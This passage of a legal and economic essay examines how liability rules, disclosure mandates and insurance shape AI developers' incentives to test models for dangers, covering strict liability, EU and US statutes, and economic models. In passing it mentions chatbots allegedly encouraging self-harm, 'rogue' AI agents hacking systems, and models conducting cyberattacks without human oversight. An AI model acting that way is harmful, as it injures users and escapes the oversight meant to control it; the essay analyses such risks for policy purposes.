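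This weakens the argument that liability compels diligence, but more for some products than for others. Courts that reject a separate claim for failure to test will still consider the lack of testing when deciding whether a design or warning was reasonable. Plaintiffs have the most difficulty when a test takes many years, as it did with implants, because nobody can run it in time for the trial. With a chatbot, the plaintiff's expert may be able to run the missing test after the injury. A developer that expects this has a good reason to run the test before release.

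The expert would still have to show that a reasonable test would have caught the problem. Suppose a model encourages self-harm in one out of every 100,000 long conversations. A developer that simulated 5,000 long conversations before release would have had about a 95% chance of missing this behavior. With millions of users, it could injure many people, but a family's lawyers would probably have to argue that the company should have noticed it in records of real conversations or designed a more sensitive test.

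Plaintiffs would have an even harder time if researchers did not yet know how to test for the danger. A court could say that the developer should have done more research, but the plaintiff would have little evidence of what that research would have found.

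## Rules that penalise ignorance or make knowledge irrelevant

Lawmakers could change the rules so that a company no longer gains from not studying risks. They could make developers pay for harm regardless of what they knew, have courts draw conclusions against a company that did no testing or withheld its records, or require the research by statute. Such rules are called information-forcing because they aim to make the party best placed to learn about a risk produce the information.

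### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the chatbot company could not defend itself by arguing that no reasonable test would have caught the problem. It would pay for the injuries whether or not it had studied long conversations, so any study that cost less than the payouts it prevented would save the company money.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants strict liability for advanced AI. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to van der Merwe and colleagues, who saw tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. Weil thinks liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI while people who had no say bear most of the risk (*The limits of liability*, 2024). Courts could adopt strict liability without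 new legislation by classing frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. They already treat blasting this way because it stays dangerous even when people do it carefully.

Weil also argues that negligence law cannot cover some of the worst failures, because if nobody knows how to predict or prevent a model's behavior, a plaintiff cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to foresee. Each had claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. This is limited evidence,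 since many of the early suits concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, which is a fairly predictable danger.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would only partly remove the penalty for knowledge. Plaintiffs could still use a company's internal findings to seek punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish both, but he considers this a serious drawback because compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

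Strict liability could make some findings more legally damaging to the developer that produces them. A developer that can show it took reasonable care may avoid liability for negligence even if the plaintiff proves that its model caused an injury. Under strict liability, that proof may be enough for the plaintiff to win, so the developer has more to lose from research that could provide it.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose that with private weights, criminals would use the model in ten cyberattacks, and victims could trace six of them. With public weights, there would be twenty attacks, but victims could trace only two. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for six attacks if it kept the weights private and two if it published them, so it would save money by publishing, even though this would double the number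 of attacks. Under negligence, the developer might pay for none if it kept the weights private and monitored their use, but it could still have to pay for two if it published them carelessly.

The example works only if a jury would regard the public release as careless. Ramakrishnan thinks that releasing the weights of a model with hacking abilities might often be good for society because defenders can use it too, though he considers it an open question whether such models help attackers or defenders more. Still, the example shows that a company's evidence can matter even under a rule that makes its knowledge irrelevant. He concludes that strict liability discourages investigation more than negligence does in one respect and less in another.

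The balance probably depends on whether the victim can prove causation. In a lawsuit over harm to a teenager who used a chatbot, the family already has much of the evidence if his conversations survive, so the developer gains little by avoiding research. Strict liability would then prevent the developer from arguing that the danger was unforeseeable. It would help the victims of an untraceable cyberattack much less. This fits the argument in *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) that different kinds of AI harm call for different rules.

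Some AI disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, so the prospect of paying compensation cannot fully deter developers from risking them. Weil therefore has a separate proposal to allow punitive damages in "near miss" cases, where a model caused a smaller harm associated with the larger risk. He would also drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness, which would make the developer's state of mind less important. However, a court would need to estimate the larger risk to set the amount, and the developer's own research might be the best evidence. A developer that had estimated a high chance of catastrophe could then pay more because it had done the research.

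Weil concedes that liability alone does not solve the public good problem of safety research. A better way to test or control a model is hard to keep secret, and every developer can use it once it is known. The company that paid for the research gets only part of the benefit, so companies do too little safety research. Strict liability gives a developer a reason to reduce the harm its own models cause, but no reason to consider the harm its research would prevent at other companies. Weil suggests supplementing liability with prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy.

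The idea has support outside universities. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and void contracts that force others to bear the cost. The bill would leave negligence claims in place, so plaintiffs could still use proof of what a developer knew, though they would not need it to win compensation.

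### Penalties for failing to investigate

Another approach keeps the requirement of causation but stops companies from benefiting when causation can't be proven because they failed to test. Wagner proposed in 1997 that courts shift the burden of proof on causation to manufacturers that had not done basic safety testing. If nobody had studied the solvent, the worker with cancer would no longer lose automatically, and the manufacturer would have to produce evidence that the solvent did not cause the cancer.

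This rule would give manufacturers more reason to test, though some reason to avoid testing would remain. A manufacturer that did no research would face a presumption that its product caused the injury. One that tested and got a reassuring result would escape the presumption and have evidence for its defense. One that got a bad result would probably lose on causation either way, but would also have created proof that it knew of the danger. Ignorance would still give some protection against punitive damages, but much less against paying compensation.

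Margaret Berger's proposal, also from 1997, went further by letting injured people recover damages without proving that a product can cause their kind of injury, if the company had failed to develop and disclose important information about the product's risks. This counters the incentive to stay ignorant more directly, but the neglected research may concern a product that turns out to be harmless. A company like Dow Corning, which put off research on its breast implants, might then pay for illnesses it did not cause. Wagner's presumption is easier to defend on this point because the manufacturer can rebut it when good evidence becomes available.

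Both proposals require courts to decide how much research is enough. For chemicals, Wagner could point to a list of established laboratory tests. No equally settled list exists for AI models, and a fixed list might lead developers to run only the listed tests. Developers would also need protection for questions that testing cannot yet answer, because otherwise the presumption would penalise even those who had done all the research they could.

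A rule aimed only at missing tests would also fail to catch a company that paid for misleading ones. Wagner took up this problem in her later article on deliberate ignorance, where she looked for a new role for tort law when companies control the research that decides their liability. To catch such a company, a court would have to examine how it designed its studies and what it did about unwelcome results, which is harder than checking whether a study exists.

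Ramakrishnan considers several penalties that legislatures could add to the present system. A developer that lost a lawsuit would owe extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or had not taken reasonable measures to do so. It would also owe them if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate such risks periodically. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the developer had not hired such investigators. Similar penalties could apply if the developer had omitted a specific precaution that a comparable company used and that might plausibly have prevented the disaster.

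Personal liability might have more effect than a fine on the company, because it would give the manager in Wagner's example, who puts off a study and expects to have moved on before anyone falls ill, something to lose. Under the rule on comparable companies, one cautious developer could also make carelessness riskier for the rest.

But most of these penalties apply only after a plaintiff has won. If the plaintiff needed the missing research to prove causation, the company owes no extra damages. Even where a plaintiff might win without it, the penalty would have to be large. Suppose disclosing an incident would raise the chance of a successful lawsuit from 5% to 50%. A company interested only in money would keep quiet unless silence made the eventual award more than ten times as large. The US Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards above nine times compensation will satisfy the Constitution,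 so a legislature might have to collect the rest as a fine.

Ramakrishnan thinks such measures are worth considering but unlikely to outweigh the incentives that liability creates, so he wants the law to require research before anyone is hurt.

### Presumptions against companies that withhold evidence

The European Union has chosen a rule between these extremes. Its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, injured people there generally cannot rely on the directive itself to sue a private company.

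An injured person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. Many European courts lack anything like American discovery, so the directive lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. A developer that hid a troubling study would therefore risk losing on the question of defectiveness.

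The duty to disclose covers evidence at the company's disposal. A court can order the chatbot company to hand over its test results, but it cannot use this rule to presume a defect just because the company never ran the tests. On its own, the presumption discourages companies from concealing evidence but might also discourage them from gathering it.

Other presumptions reduce that advantage. A court must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use. It must also presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The family in the chatbot example might use these rules even if the company had no study to disclose. The company could then try to rebut the presumption, and good test results would help.

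The directive also lets a manufacturer escape liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a company can't use its own staff's ignorance as a defense. This is stricter than asking what a reasonable company would have found. If the manufacturer keeps updating its software, the relevant period can continue long after the first sale.

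This defense gives an individual company little reward for ignorance, but it can protect a whole industry if nobody has studied a risk. If no accessible research could have revealed a behavior, every developer may be able to use the defense, but a developer that discovers the behavior itself will have trouble claiming that discovery was impossible. A few companies do much of the relevant research in frontier AI, so an unpopular question could stay unanswered for a long time. The directive lets member states keep or adopt some exceptions to the defense, so the result may vary by country.

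This is less worrying in Europe than in the United States, for two reasons. European courts rarely award punitive damages, so proof of actual knowledge usually costs a defendant less. Compensation under the directive also doesn't depend on whether the developer was careless. The Commission had proposed similar rules on disclosure and presumptions for AI claims that do depend on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

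### Duties to assess and report

A statute can require research before anyone is injured. The main examples for frontier AI are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, which differ in how much they let a developer decide what to study.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of the assessments they did under the framework, the results, and how much they used outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

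SB 53 largely lets a company decide how to evaluate its own models. It does not prescribe particular tests, set a level of risk at which a company must withhold a model, or require outside evaluation. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company that has measured little can comply by truthfully describing what it has measured. A company can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

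The law covers only some dangers. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as help with making biological weapons or, in the provision Ramakrishnan quotes, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that encourages self-harm in separate conversations with many users would not qualify, so SB 53 would not require the study that the company in the example is considering.

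New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will take effect in January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Developers still mostly decide which tests to run.

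The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. As *Catastrophic Liability* notes, these duties depend on computing power and capabilities, not on how a particular customer uses the model.

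Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to examine risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and to look for others. The code is voluntary, but a company that complies another way must still do some evaluation. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported in August that the EU had begun enforcing the Act.

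The EU's AI Act requires developers to do much more research than they have to publish. They send most of their safety documents to the Commission's AI Office, which must protect confidential information, and the Act's code of practice asks them to publish summaries only where necessary. This confidentiality may make it easier to study dangers candidly. But developers keep copies of the documents, and an American plaintiff could still request them in discovery. Because a required study can create the same evidence as a voluntary one, developers will still prefer narrow questions and methods likely to give reassuring results unless someone checks their work.

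Ramakrishnan would give independent parties that power. He accepts that they could be private firms or government officials, and that regulation could range from disclosure requirements to the intensive supervision that governments apply to nuclear power. In either case, the developer could no longer decide alone that it had looked hard enough for risks. The evaluators, who now depend on the developer's goodwill, would need enough expertise and access to disagree with it.

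### Federal proposals in the United States

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better. In October, a new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. Legal experts told Eastland that the law remains unsettled on how careful developers must be and how they share responsibility with their models' users.

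Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed strict liability for AI developers. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them, Wu (2026) reported on 7 October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Developers could no longer escape liability by showing that a danger was unforeseeable, but Ramakrishnan's objection about evidence of causation would still apply.

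Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a narrower bill on AI agents that hack computer systems. The day before chairing a Senate hearing on such attacks, Hawley announced a plan to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness usually requires awareness of a serious risk, so a developer might be safer not knowing how well its model can hack. Stanciuc describes the bill as requiring reasonable limits on hacking abilities. That standard would be closer to negligence, and ignorance would be a weaker defense. At the hearing, law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

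Other bills would require disclosure and outside checks. In June, Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its main requirements for large frontier developers are to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to third-party audits, according to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In July they introduced one part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits and transparency reports. An auditor could find gaps in testing that SB 53 allows developers to leave, though how many would depend on the auditor's access and standards.

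In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) reported in mid-September that the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Their draft would also override state AI laws, so it could replace the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

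Reuters, whose reporting Stan summarizes, described that duty as a requirement to mitigate known major risks. If the final bill covers only risks a developer knows about, it will give developers a new reason not to look for others. An earlier Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act, would instead require developers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Under that wording, a developer that had never studied a risk could still breach the duty.

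## What economic models predict about testing and disclosure

Economists usually study liability by assuming that a company does whatever costs it least and working out how a legal rule changes those costs. Their models are much simpler than any real lawsuit, but they make it easier to see when a company would pay to learn about a risk and when it would rather not know.

### Perfect courts

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out the standard model of how much a company spends on care. If the company spends x on precautions, the chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. Under strict liability, the company pays both parts of the sum, so it chooses that level. Under negligence, it pays for the harm only if it spent less than the court requires. If the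 court requires the best level, the company spends that much, because spending less would make it liable and spending more would gain it nothing.

Negligence and strict liability have the same effect on care only if the court can determine the best level of care and observe what the company did. Shavell points out that courts cannot set a standard for behavior they cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Negligence therefore gives the driver no reason to check often enough, but strict liability does. The search for unexpected dangers may be similarly hard to observe. A jury can see whether a developer ran a well-known test, but not how hard its staff looked for problems that nobody had described before.

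In this model the company already knows how dangerous its activity is. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked what happens when the company does not know but can pay to find out. To illustrate his results with invented figures, suppose an AI model has a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause $200 million of harm. A test that would reveal the flaw costs $5 million. Fixing the flaw costs $30 million and still leaves $40 million of harm.

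Without the test, the expected harm is 10% of $200 million, or $20 million. With the test, society pays $5 million plus a 10% chance of another $70 million for the fix and the remaining harm, an average of $12 million. The test therefore saves an average of $8 million, because the company can use the result to decide when the fix is worth making. Applying the fix to every model without testing would cost an average of $34 million, more than doing nothing.

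Shavell found that strict liability leads companies to acquire the right amount of information. In the illustration, a company that always pays for the harm it causes expects to pay $20 million if it doesn't test and $12 million if it does. Society faces the same costs, so the company runs the test.

Shavell concluded that under negligence, whether companies acquire the right amount of information depends on the details of the rule, according to *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014). Under some versions he considered, liability depends on both whether the company informed itself and how much care it took, while under others it depends only on care.

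In the illustration, whether the company tests depends on the legal standard. If a court judges the company only by what it knew, a company that never tested had no reason to make a $30 million fix, so it was not careless and pays nothing. Testing would cost $5 million plus a 10% chance of having to make the fix, or $8 million on average, so the company doesn't test. If the court instead judges the company by what it should have learned, skipping the test is itself careless, and the company expects to pay the full $20 million. Testing and making any needed fix meets the standard and costs only $8 million on average, so the company tests.

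A company may even test too much. In another 1992 article, Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued that negligence can make information worth more to a company than to society, because a company that meets the standard escapes liability. In the illustration, a company with this protection would pay up to $17 million for the test. Society should pay no more than $13 million, because someone still suffers the harm that remains after the fix.

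In these models, holding firms liable for what they should have known encourages research. Liability discourages research when it covers only what firms actually knew, as under California's rule on negligent failure to recall.

### When victims cannot prove causation

Wagner objects to the result on strict liability, arguing that Shavell mistakenly assumed victims had another source of information with which to win their cases. If they had none, ignorance would protect the company under both strict liability and negligence.

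Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, allows for part of this problem, noting that liability gives weaker incentives to the extent that injurers might escape suit. He compares it with a tax on expected harm, which a company would pay whether or not anyone sued, and concludes that a tax should make up for the cases that liability misses. But the state would have to estimate the expected harm to set the tax, and for a danger that nobody has studied, this would require the same research that the victims lack.

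Wagner argues that a company can improve its chance of escaping suit by not doing research. If every company had the same chance, the only effect would be weaker liability. To include Wagner's argument in the illustration, let q be the chance that victims of an untested flaw prove their case and recover their losses. Not testing then costs the company 20q million dollars, which is $20 million if victims always recover and $10 million if they recover half the time.

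Now suppose that the test record gives victims of the harm that remains after the fix a 0.9 chance of recovering damages, and that the court doubles those damages because the record proves the company knew of the danger. If the test finds the flaw, the company pays $30 million for the fix and expects to pay 0.9 × 2 × $40 million, or $72 million, in damages, for a total of $102 million. The chance of this is 10%, so it adds an average of $10.2 million to the $5 million cost of the test. The company therefore tests only if 20q is more than 15.2, or q is more than 0.76.

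Under other rules, the same calculation gives lower thresholds.

| Rule | Expected cost of testing ($ million) | Company tests if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Record helps victims and damages double | 5 + 0.1 × (30 + 0.9 × 2 × 40) = 15.2 | 15.2 ÷ 20 = 0.76 |
| Record helps victims, ordinary damages | 5 + 0.1 × (30 + 0.9 × 40) = 11.6 | 11.6 ÷ 20 = 0.58 |
| Record is privileged, ordinary damages | 5 + 0.1 × (30 + 40q) = 8 + 4q | 8 ÷ 16 = 0.50 |
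| Testing and fixing is a full defense | 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 8 | 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40 |
| Only actual knowledge counts | at least 8 | never tests |

With an evidentiary privilege, victims cannot use the test record, so people harmed after the fix have the same chance q of recovering damages as victims of an untested flaw. The company tests if 20q is more than 8 + 4q, which is true when q is above one half. If the company is liable only for flaws it actually knew about, victims of an untested flaw cannot recover, so q is 0 and any money spent on a test is a loss.

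Society would gain $8 million from the test in every row. When q is below the threshold, the company skips it anyway.

If victims have the same difficulty proving causation under strict liability, the threshold is again 0.58. An untested flaw still costs the company 20q, and the test record still helps victims of the remaining harm prove causation. If courts could also double damages for a known danger, the threshold would be 0.76, as under negligence. Replacing negligence with strict liability would therefore give the company no more reason to test in this example.

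The two rules give the same answer partly because the example assumes that a company that tested and made the fix must still pay for most of the remaining harm. Under negligence, this assumes that a jury usually finds the company's efforts inadequate. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, cite a model by Richard Craswell and John Calfee in which negligence resembles strict liability when companies are uncertain what standard of care a court will apply. The standard for AI developers is very uncertain, but assuming they almost always lose may be too pessimistic. If a company that tested expected to pay for only 45% of the remaining harm, without doubling, the threshold would fall to 0.49.

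### Which changes would make the company test

Even with a full defense, the company will test only if it expects to pay at least $8 million of the $20 million in expected harm, because the test and a possible fix cost that much. The threshold is therefore still 0.40. If victims of an untested flaw recover in less than 40% of cases, protecting the test record won't lead the company to test. To change its decision, the law would have to make it easier for those victims to win, as Wagner's proposed presumption would, or require the test directly.

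The chance of recovery, q, probably varies with the kind of harm. If a chatbot's conversations with an injured teenager were saved, q might be 0.9, and the company would test even under the harshest rule in the table. If an unidentified criminal used a model with public weights, q might be 0.1, and the company would not test under any of the rules. Privileges and defenses matter most when q is between these extremes. At a q of 0.55, the company would test if the test record were privileged but not if victims could use it.

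Punitive damages have the largest effect in the table, but the effect depends on which companies have to pay them. The first row assumes that a jury punishes a company that found a flaw and fixed most of it. Some juries might do this, but a company that found the flaw and did nothing would be a more obvious target. It would expect to pay 0.9 × 2 × $200 million, or $360 million, compared with $102 million if it made the fix. Doubled damages therefore make companies less willing to test, but they give a company that has tested a strong reason to act on the result.

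A jury might also punish a company for recklessly failing to test. If victims of an untested flaw received double damages too, not testing would cost 40q. The threshold would then be 15.2 ÷ 40, or 0.38, which is lower than when all victims receive ordinary damages. So punitive damages discourage testing if courts award them only for known dangers, but can encourage it if courts also award them for recklessly failing to test.

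The result also depends on how well the fix works. If it leaves $100 million of harm instead of $40 million, testing is still just worthwhile for society, at an average cost of $18 million compared with $20 million without testing. But if the test record doubles victims' damages, testing costs the company $26 million. That is more than it would pay for an untested flaw even if every victim recovered, so it wouldn't test at any value of q. With ordinary damages, it would test if q exceeded 0.85.

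If no fix exists, the company may have to withdraw the model. Suppose this would cost it $100 million in lost profits but prevent all the harm. Testing would then cost the company $15 million on average, and it would test only if q exceeded 0.75. There would be no victims to use the test record, so privileges and defenses would make no difference. The risk of having to give up a profitable product can therefore discourage testing as much as the risk of creating evidence does. This case may be the most realistic one for an AI developer looking for behavior it doesn't know how to remove.

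### What the illustration leaves out

The figures are invented, and different ones would give different thresholds. A real company wouldn't know before testing that the chance of a flaw was 10%, or that the harm would be $200 million. If its staff already suspected a problem, the value of the test and the chance of being sued for skipping it would be higher.

The example also simplifies causation by making a company that skipped the test pay for all $200 million of harm, although testing and fixing would have prevented only $160 million of it. If the court made the company pay only for the harm its carelessness caused, not testing would cost 16q instead of 20q, and the threshold with testing and fixing as a full defense would rise from 0.40 to 0.50.

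Reputation could either discourage or encourage testing. If news of a discovered flaw cost the company $50 million in sales, this would add $5 million to the expected cost of testing, bringing it to $20.2 million under the harshest rule. The company would then not test even if victims of untested flaws always recovered damages. But an accident that surprised the company could also drive customers away, and they might be less forgiving if they learned that it had skipped an obvious test.

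Regulators can make a company test even when victims have little chance of winning. An expected fine of $5 million for skipping the test would lower the highest threshold from 0.76 to 0.51, and an expected fine above $15.2 million would make the company test even if no victim could recover. Requiring research by statute has this advantage, but a regulator would have to know which test to require.

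A test may also help the company build a better model. If that benefit were worth $3 million, the highest threshold would fall to 0.61. Some companies and employees would also pay to avoid hurting people even if nobody could sue them. A company that cared about harm to strangers as much as harm to itself would run the test in every version of the example where testing benefits society.

### Why forcing disclosure can reduce testing

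Customers, like plaintiffs, can use a company's findings against it. Legislators may require companies to publish what they find so that customers can decide whether to buy the product. Economists have shown that this requirement can lead companies to find out less.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, examined the case in which testing costs nothing. Even then, a rule requiring disclosure can discourage sellers from testing. Without such a rule, buyers who know that testing is free will suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result. The seller can't easily prove otherwise, so it may as well test and publish any result better than buyers suspect. If the law requires sellers to publish every result, and buyers trust them to obey, buyers will infer that a silent seller didn't test and assume that its product is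 average. A seller with more to lose from a bad result than to gain from a good one may therefore prefer not to test.

Testing usually costs money, and *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) includes that cost in its model. Each company makes a different product and can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to cause. This research costs some companies less than others. Customers know the range of possible harms but can't tell whether a particular company has done the research. The model first assumes that companies are not liable for harm, so research affects their profits only through what customers will pay.

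When disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers become suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, but they can't assume the worst, because it may not have done the research. In Polinsky and Shavell's account, companies with bad results benefit because customers can't tell them apart from those that did no research. If customers knew that every company had done the research, the safest of the silent companies would publish its result to distinguish itself from the rest, then the next safest would do the same, until almost all had published.

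Mandatory disclosure makes research less valuable to a company in two ways. If the result is bad, the company must publish it, which lowers demand for its product. A company that does no research also does better than it would without the mandate, because customers know it isn't hiding a bad result.

Under mandatory disclosure, the value of research to a company is its average profit when everyone learns the truth minus its profit when everyone assumes average harm. This is E[π(h)] − π(E[h]), where h is the expected harm from the product, π(h) is the company's profit when customers believe that figure, and E is the average over the possible values. Polinsky and Shavell prove that this value is always positive, because a company that knows the truth can set a better price. In their model, a company would therefore always do research if it were free. When research costs money, a disclosure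 rule can make it no longer worth doing.

They also show that if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, research under mandatory disclosure is worth half as much to the company as to society. A company would then refuse to pay $6 million for research worth $10 million to society, because the research would be worth only $5 million to the company.

Disclosure rules can still do more good than harm, because they let customers see the bad results that companies already have. Voluntary disclosure is better for society only if it leads companies to do enough extra research, and publish enough good results from it, to outweigh the harm from the bad results they hide. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition for when this happens.

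Adding liability for negligence to the model changes little. Companies take the care the court requires, so they are not liable for harm, and customers still need to know the risks. Under strict liability, making disclosure mandatory makes no difference, because customers expect full compensation and so don't need to know how dangerous the product is, and the company includes the expected cost of compensation in its price.

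Both results assume that courts work well. If victims often fail to prove causation, customers can't rely on compensation and need to know the risks even under strict liability. The analysis of negligence also assumes that a company chooses its precautions before it learns how harmful the product is. This assumption leaves out the main benefit of the test in the illustration, where the company learns from it when to make the fix. If companies can use what they learn to make a product safer, losing some of their research does more harm than the model suggests.

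*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017), a later paper, models how strictly the state should enforce disclosure. In the model, a company that withholds results may be caught and fined. Stricter enforcement makes companies less likely to hide bad results, but it also makes them do less research. The best policy therefore does not always eliminate selective reporting.

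For AI developers, discovery in a lawsuit works somewhat like a late and partial disclosure rule. A developer that keeps a bad result private risks having plaintiffs' lawyers publicize it years later. Laws such as California's SB 53 require earlier disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests that a developer might respond by assessing fewer dangers, especially where the law lets the developer choose which tests to run.

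Their article also suggests that lawmakers could prevent this by regulating how much research companies do. If the government could do so perfectly, it should always require companies to disclose the results. In practice, regulators know too little to regulate research well. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test how a mattress burns but not whether the smoke is toxic. A list of required tests for AI models would probably have similar gaps, but a disclosure rule is still much less likely to discourage a test that the company must run anyway.

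### Insurance

Companies often have liability insurance, which can reduce their interest in testing even if the test is free and courts never make mistakes. Bajtelsmit and Thistle extend Shavell's analysis to people and companies that dislike financial risk. They find that when insurance is unavailable, these people and companies want to learn about the dangers they create, but they may prefer not to when it is available.

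Testing lets a company choose the right level of care, but it also reveals whether the company's risk is low or high. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call the uncertainty about that result "classification risk." A company that has not tested can buy insurance priced for the average risk. If it tests and learns that its product is dangerous, it must pay for more precautions and more expensive insurance. A company that is sufficiently averse to classification risk will avoid even a free test, under either strict liability or negligence.

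The earlier illustration suggests that insurance discourages testing most when the company can do little about what it finds. Suppose that victims always recover damages, the test is free, and insurers charge exactly the expected cost of claims. An untested company pays a premium of $20 million. If it tests, it has a 90% chance of paying nothing and a 10% chance of paying $70 million for the fix and insurance against the remaining harm, for an average of $7 million. Only an extremely cautious company would refuse the test. But if the $30 million fix still left $165 million of harm, a bad result would cost $195 million, and testing would cost $19.5 million on average. Many cautious companies would rather pay the $20 million premium.

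The result depends on whether insurers can tell if an applicant has investigated its risks. In earlier work, Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that companies could prefer ignorance if insurers could tell, but that investigating always had some value to the company if they couldn't. An insurer that can't tell has to worry that an applicant who claims to know nothing is hiding bad news, so it is harder to buy insurance at the average price.

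This model probably fits a doctor or a small business better than a large AI developer, whose shareholders can spread their risks across many investments. It also assumes that injurers can pay for the harm they cause, which no developer could do after a large enough catastrophe. Insurers usually renew liability policies every year, so a company with many claims may soon pay higher premiums.

Ramakrishnan's proposal to make directors personally liable would have much less effect if the company's insurance covered them. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors, who sit on a company's board but do not work for it, had to pay claims with their own money.

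## Evidence from chemical safety testing

The economic models predict that a company will skip a test if the people its product might injure have little chance of proving their case. Industrial chemicals offer a way to check this, because US manufacturers have long faced lawsuits over them but the resulting diseases may take decades to appear and are hard to trace to one product.

### What manufacturers had tested

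In 1984 the National Research Council estimated how much was known about the toxicity of substances Americans were exposed to. It began with a list of 65,725 substances in seven categories, about 53,500 after removing duplicates. It looked for minimal toxicity data on a sample of 675. It also prepared detailed dossiers on 100 and judged whether the tests were good enough to assess the danger to health.

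Wagner uses the results to show how much regulation matters. She reports that at least a partial assessment was possible for 94% of pesticides, 92% of drugs, 95% of food additives and 62% of cosmetic ingredients, but only about 10% of largely unregulated chemicals. However, the first four percentages exclude substances with less than minimal toxicity data, while the 10% is a share of all unregulated chemicals. The chart in her article shows that at least a partial assessment was possible for 34% of pesticides, and that another 2% had only minimal toxicity data. Dividing 34 by 36 gives her 94%, and the same calculation produces her other three high figures.

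The chart allows a fairer comparison:

| Category | Substances listed | At least a partial assessment possible | No toxicity data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 1,815 | 36% | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 3,350 | 34% | 38% |
| Food additives | 8,627 | 19% | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | 16% | 56% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 12,860 | 11% | 78% |
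| Other chemicals, under 1 million pounds a year | 13,911 | 12% | 76% |
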